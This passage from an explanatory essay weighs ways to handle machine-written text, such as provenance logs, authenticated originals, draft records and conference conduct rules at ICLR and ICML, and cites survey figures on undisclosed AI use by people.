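| Records of how work was made | Drafts, declarations or an AI tool that logs its use | Writers, and whoever reads the records | AI use that nobody recorded |
| Rules about conduct | Clear standards and people able to check the work | The person who signs the work, and the checkers | Rules whose purpose is that a person does the work |

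Logs help most in an investigation, because investigators can use them to trace a reworded text to an account. It is harder to decide how many people should be able to search them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes guidance on letting search engines index the records of free AI models. Any reader could then look for a close match without asking the company for access. But people ask chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and a public index would expose far more than allowing searches only by court order.

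Authenticated originals let a photographer show that a camera took the real picture, instead of requiring proof that a machine made the fake. This can protect an honest person with the right equipment, but it may also cast suspicion on anyone without it. A witness with an old phone may have a genuine picture but no signed file to support it.

Records of the work are the best way to clear an innocent writer, since a series of drafts shows how an argument developed. A record can be as simple as the form Kim and colleagues suggest, on which reviewers would describe how they used a language model. Some reviewers wanted the conference to provide its own model and log its use. Neither measure stops people from using another model without disclosing it. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI against their organization's policy, and over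 half had hidden their AI use and presented AI output as their own.

Rules about conduct can apply whether or not a machine wrote the text. The policies that ICLR announced for 2026 require people to disclose any use of a language model, but also make them responsible for their work whatever tools they used. In a later response to machine-written papers and reviews, the conference repeated that nobody may make false claims or fabricate data, with or without a model. An editor can enforce that by checking whether a cited paper exists, and this check still works if the citation has been reworded. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* likewise makes reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews under both of its policies, but in the survey only about 83% of reviewers who used a language model said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews.

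Checking the work takes expertise and time, which are already scarce at a conference with 24,661 papers, but it may be the better use of them where quality is the main concern. In ICML's experiment, switching papers to the ban on AI use hardly changed their average scores, and 27.0% were accepted with the ban compared with 26.5% without it. Widespread rule-breaking probably made the two groups more alike, so the experiment doesn't show that AI use has no effect.

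Some rules against using language models exist for reasons other than the quality of the work. An examiner wants to know what the student can do, and a confidential paper shouldn't go to a company that might keep a copy. Authors required reviewers to work without language models on 29.4% of ICML's main-track papers. A model-written review of one of these papers would break the conference's promise to those authors even if it were accurate and fair, and nobody could detect the breach by checking whether the review was right.
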